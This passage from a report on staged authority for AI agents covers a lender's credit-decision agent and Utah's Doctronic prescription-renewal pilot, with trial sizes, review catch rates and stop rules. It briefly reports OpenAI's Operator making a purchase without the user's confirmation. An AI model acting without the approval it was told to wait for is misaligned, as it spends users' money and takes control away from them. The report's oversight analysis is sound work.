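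This calculation assumes that human review catches no errors. If the lender has shown that its underwriters catch at least half of the errors in drafts, the agent can err once in 500 applications and the final decisions will still meet the limit. Then 1,497 cases without an error are enough, which takes about 14 days. However, measuring the underwriters' catch rate with planted errors takes ten weeks, so the lender saves time only later, when it tests new versions of the agent and already knows that rate.

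The trial may not be clean, so the lender decides in advance how it will treat each result:

| Result for wrongful refusals | Rate the lender can rule out | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| None in 1,497 cases | Above 1 in 500 | Recommending, if underwriters catch at least half of the errors |
| None in 2,995 cases | Above 1 in 1,000 | Meeting the limit without relying on review |
| One in 2,995 cases | Above about 1 in 630 | Recommending, if underwriters catch at least half of the errors |
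| One in about 4,740 cases | Above 1 in 1,000 | Meeting the limit without relying on review, if the plan allowed one failure |

After one failure in 2,995 cases, the agent could be making as many as 63 wrongful refusals a year. If underwriters caught half of them, about 32 would get through, within the limit of 40. The lender could therefore let the agent recommend decisions but not make them alone. A plan that allowed one failure from the start would run for about 43 days instead of 27.

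An error that nobody can detect is a more serious problem for the plan. For example, the agent might leave out a payslip that an applicant sent. If both underwriters read only the folder the agent assembled, they would see an incomplete application and agree with the refusal, however long the trial ran. The lender must either give the underwriters the applicant's original messages so they can spot the omission, or stop using the agent to collect documents.

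### Evidence for each role

The table applies the lender's limit of one wrongful refusal in 1,000 to the four roles. It is this report's own synthesis, not a legal standard. Each role also needs the evidence listed above it, except where the table sets a stricter figure.

| Role | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| Preparing material | 1,497 clean cases, checked against the original documents; underwriters catch at least half of planted omissions and misread figures; every forbidden action fails when staff attempt it |
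| Recommending | Underwriters also catch at least half of planted errors in decisions and reasons; a comparison of refusals across groups of applicants; repeated runs on altered files to test the stated reasons |
| Acting after approval | The same share of errors caught on the actual approval screen, at normal working speed; software outside the agent blocks any action that nobody has confirmed; staff have practised reversing a payment |
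| Acting alone | 2,995 clean cases in each important group of applicants; attacks by specialists; a repeat of the main tests by an independent tester; a working shutdown and a way to find and compensate everyone affected |

Using an agent to prepare material requires nearly as much evidence as using one to make recommendations, because an underwriter can't correct a document she never sees. For the third role, an instruction to wait for approval is not enough. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

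The lender can widen the agent's authority in small steps and write down the condition for each step beforehand. It might begin with one application in ten and move to all of them once the underwriters' rechecks have stayed within the limit for a month. It could later let the agent approve small loans alone while an underwriter still reviews and signs every refusal. This would save time, but any group the agent approved less often would wait longer for a decision. Acting alone on live credit decisions would also put the agent in the OCC's highest risk tier.

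### Events that stop the agent or require requalification

The assurance case for the lender's agent expired after any serious error in the monthly check of 300 drafts. The lender's limit was one error in 500 drafts, and an agent at that limit would have at least one error in the check in 45% of months. The lender could instead investigate every error but reduce the agent's authority only after three in one month. An agent at the limit would then lose authority by chance about once in 43 months, while one that erred once in 100 drafts would reach three errors in more than half of all months.

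| Event | Immediate response | Before the agent resumes or the change takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| An action outside the permitted use, even a harmless one | Disconnect the agent | Close the gap and repeat the forbidden-action tests |
| Three serious errors in 300 rechecked drafts | Return to collecting documents, or disconnect the agent if the errors arose there | Find everyone affected, correct the cause and run a new trial |
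| A new model or prompt | Keep the old version in service | Run the new version in shadow mode for 1,497 or 2,995 cases, depending on its role |
| A new tool, data source or permission | Leave it switched off | Test its limits and every kind of case it affects |
| A new group of applicants or new lending rules | Send the affected cases to staff | Collect separate evidence for them |
| Underwriters catch less than half of planted errors | Stop relying on their review in the calculation | Improve the review and measure it again |

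If the supplier replaced the model every three months, a 27-day trial of an agent that acts alone would take up almost a third of the time before the next replacement. The contract should require the supplier to keep the old model available during the trial. Otherwise, the lender will have to choose between using an untested agent and using none.

### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah began an experiment with staged authority in health care before it had much evidence. The company Doctronic runs an AI system that handles patients' requests to renew prescriptions. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws do not allow this, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled it did not plan to intervene.

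Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains the terms for Doctronic's prescription-renewal system. The parties signed these terms in October 2025 for 12 months, with one possible extension. Patients prove their identity and photograph their medicine's label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a database of prescription records, and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in health. It then approves a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It cannot start a treatment or change a dose, and its list of about 190 drugs excludes controlled substances.

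The agreement has three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, the system sends renewals directly to the pharmacy and physicians review them afterwards. From then on, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician in any phase, and the state can end the agreement at any time.

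These numbers are small for the decision they support. If physicians found no harmful renewals among the first 250 patients, the rate of harmful renewals could still be about 1.2%. If they found none among all 1,250, it could still be about 0.25%. The list has about 190 drugs, so 250 patients with one renewal each would average little more than one case per drug. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes a stricter rule of 250 reviews for each class of medicine, but the numbers in the agreement refer to patients. The agreement also names benchmarks, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark for them.

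As advance evidence, Doctronic offered a study of 500 urgent-care consultations that its two founders co-wrote with others. Its system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and the treatment plans agreed in 99.2%. Agreement does not prove that either was right. Urgent care also mostly deals with new complaints, while the risk in renewing a prescription is that something, such as the patient's kidney function, has changed since a doctor last examined her.

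In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked for the immediate suspension of Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every renewal needs a clinical reassessment, and that patients who go without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, objected to the limited evidence, the lack of planned independent evaluation and the company's disclaimers of liability. It added that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for other checks.

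The state refused to suspend the pilot. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a physician was still approving every renewal and that the system would have to show consistent safety before each new phase. As long as the physicians catch errors, this answers the fear of immediate harm, but not the complaint that the state designed the later phases without the board.

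**Results.** Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the figures for the first five months, which come from Doctronic's own physicians and a small sample. For every 1,000 requests, they work out as follows:

- The AI recommended renewal in 720. The reviewing physician agreed in about 655 and wanted more information in the other 65.
- The AI passed 280 to a physician, who considered this appropriate in about 193 and too cautious in about 87.

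A second physician then reviewed the cases where the first had wanted more information. In 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one of the two found renewal appropriate. This method could only raise the level of agreement, because the second physician did not review the cases the first had approved and so could not object to them. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, reports no serious safety incidents. It also reports that outside testers found possible vulnerabilities to hostile users, and that the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

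None of these figures is an error rate, because a physician who asks for a blood test may be too careful, and one who agrees with the AI may have missed the same danger it did. Utah could learn more by planting unsafe renewals among the requests and counting how many the physicians stop.

Utah has since started an independent review and set up a working group with the board. The *Policy Memorandum* (2026) of 6 May from the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list. Patients on certain blood thinners would have to answer questions about bleeding, and any warning sign would send the case to a physician. The office also wanted Doctronic to delete a clause stating that it could not be liable for malpractice. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports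 that the state dropped two drugs. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reports that a physician still had to approve every renewal in October 2026.

Further changes to an agent could weaken the evidence already collected. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more of the requests it had been too cautious about. The tuned system might then approve some of the 193 requests it had been right not to approve, so it would need a new trial. In TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, Michelle Mello of Stanford University similarly fears that suppliers will make large changes after adoption with less scrutiny.

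Utah handled a later pilot differently. Since October 2026, an app from Nolla Health has prescribed eight acne creams and gels. HealthDay reports that physicians review prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance, for the next 400 afterwards, and then at least 10% each month. Nolla met the licensing board before approval, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews. Reviewing fewer prescriptions is easier to defend here because the likely side effects are redness and dry skin.

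### Human error or an absolute limit

Oskowitz has called his system "infinitely safer than a human doctor," according to Becker's Hospital Review. Agreement rates cannot support that claim, but the argument for comparing such systems with people is a serious one. If the lender's underwriters, working alone, wrongly refuse one applicant in 500, they make 80 such errors a year. An agent that cut that number to 40 would help applicants, but a limit of 20 would exclude it and the 80 errors would continue.

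The Utah memorandum makes this argument about medical records. Critics wanted Doctronic to obtain each patient's full record before renewing a prescription. The office replied that many human prescribers work without one. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill using their own records, and online doctors renew prescriptions for patients they have never met.

The same memorandum contains the best reply. A pharmacist can talk to the patient in person and may remember her, and an emergency doctor can examine her. Doctronic's system has only her typed answers and the prescription record, and missing test results matter most in long-term illness. Comparing the system with humans is fair only if the humans handle the same kind of case and the comparison accounts for whatever else they know. As a compromise, the office recommended requiring Doctronic to encourage patients to share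 their records or speak to a clinician, while allowing patients to decline.

An absolute limit is also useful because many institutions have never measured their own error rate, so "no worse than people" can mean almost anything. Existing practice may also be unacceptable. For example, a lender that has always treated some applicants unlawfully cannot use its record as the standard. Aviation regulators set an absolute limit rather than comparing an aircraft's failure rate with its pilots'. Rabanser and colleagues cite a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

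The lender can use both standards. The agent should make no more wrongful refusals than underwriters working alone, and never more than one in 1,000. The shadow trial helps to estimate the underwriters' rate, because two underwriters judge each file separately. When they disagree, a senior colleague can decide who was wrong. Only the absolute limit makes sense for disclosures and other failures that one agent could repeat hundreds of times in an hour.

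### The cost of waiting for proof

A long trial also harms people if the agent would have made better decisions than the staff. The Utah office cites an estimate that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 American deaths a year. It also notes that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so a strict requirement for medical records could exclude many of the people with the most to gain. However, the deaths in that estimate have many causes, and faster prescription renewals address only some of them. Until Utah measures whether patients miss fewer doses, it is uncertain how much benefit they would lose from a delay.

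The lender can estimate the harm from running a trial first and the harm from skipping it. Suppose its underwriters make 80 wrongful refusals a year without an agent, and a good agent would reduce this to 40. Delaying a good agent for a 27-day trial would then lead to about three wrongful refusals that it would have prevented. But if the agent is bad and wrongly refuses one applicant in 100, skipping the trial would add about 24 in the same period. On average, the trial does less harm if the chance of a bad agent is more than about 11%. A lender that has only the supplier's word for a new product's quality could hardly put the chance lower than that.

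The case for more testing weakens after the first month, because an agent that failed once in 100 cases would have almost no chance of completing 2,995 without a failure. Holding the agent back for another nine months to show a failure rate of one in 10,000 would lead to about 30 avoidable refusals, and would protect applicants only against much smaller differences in failure rate. The lender should therefore start using the agent in a role where its work is reviewed, and collect the remaining evidence there. The extra months could still be worthwhile if a failure could cause irreversible harm, such as a dangerous drug interaction.

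### Errors that hit many people alike

Two agents may each wrongly refuse 40 applicants a year, with one agent's errors scattered across all applicants and the other's concentrated among employees of a single firm. The concentrated errors may be discriminatory if that firm's staff come mainly from one ethnic group. They can also affect the same person at several lenders. If three lenders each wrongly refuse one applicant in 1,000, all three will refuse only one in a billion if their errors are independent, but one in 1,000 if they use the same model and it makes the same mistake each time.

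On the other hand, repeated errors are easier to repair than scattered ones, which the lender would have to find one by one. Once the lender discovers that its agent misreads one firm's payslips, it can search its records, reopen all 40 files and correct the fault. A stricter limit on every repeated error could also favour an erratic agent over a consistent one whose weakness the lender could work around.

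The case for a stricter limit therefore depends on how many people an error affects before anyone notices it. An error that affects 2% of applicants would affect about 67 people a month, and a random check of 300 files would include about six of them. An error that affects 0.1% has a 26% chance of appearing in each monthly check, so the lender would take about four months on average to find it. By then it would have affected about 13 people. These figures assume that the underwriters recognise the error when they see it. If they would not, or if the lender could not undo the harm, repeated errors do deserve a stricter limit than scattered human ones.

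### When to use simpler software

An agent is a poor choice for any step that the lender can write as a complete rule. Once a payslip's pay period is known, an ordinary program can calculate annual income by always multiplying fortnightly pay by 26 and monthly pay by 12. Staff can test the program at its boundaries and will get the same answer every time they enter the same input. The OCC's warning about simple agents that can start transactions still applies, so the program also needs limited permissions.

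Simpler software is also better where the lender can't gather enough evidence about an agent. If 2% of applicants, or 800 a year, are paid fortnightly, the lender would need almost four years to collect 2,995 live cases from this group. It could shorten this by using old files, or it could ask these applicants to enter how much they are paid and how often on a form and have a program check the total.

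Much of Doctronic's task might suit fixed software too. A form could check the drug against the approved list, ask the questions about bleeding and send any "yes" to a physician. The argument for a language model is that patients describe symptoms in their own words and may not recognise them in a list. The state's status page also mentions anecdotal reports that patients value help in several languages. A trial could give the form and the agent the same patient histories, deliberately including some unsafe renewals. If the form stopped as many unsafe renewals as the agent and sent no more safe ones to physicians, the agent would add risk for little gain.

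The lender would probably do best to have the agent write to applicants and read unusual documents, while ordinary programs calculate income, apply the lending rules and control who receives each letter. An underwriter would confirm the figures the agent read. The lender would then mainly need to test whether the agent finds the right documents and copies the right numbers, both of which underwriters can check against the originals.
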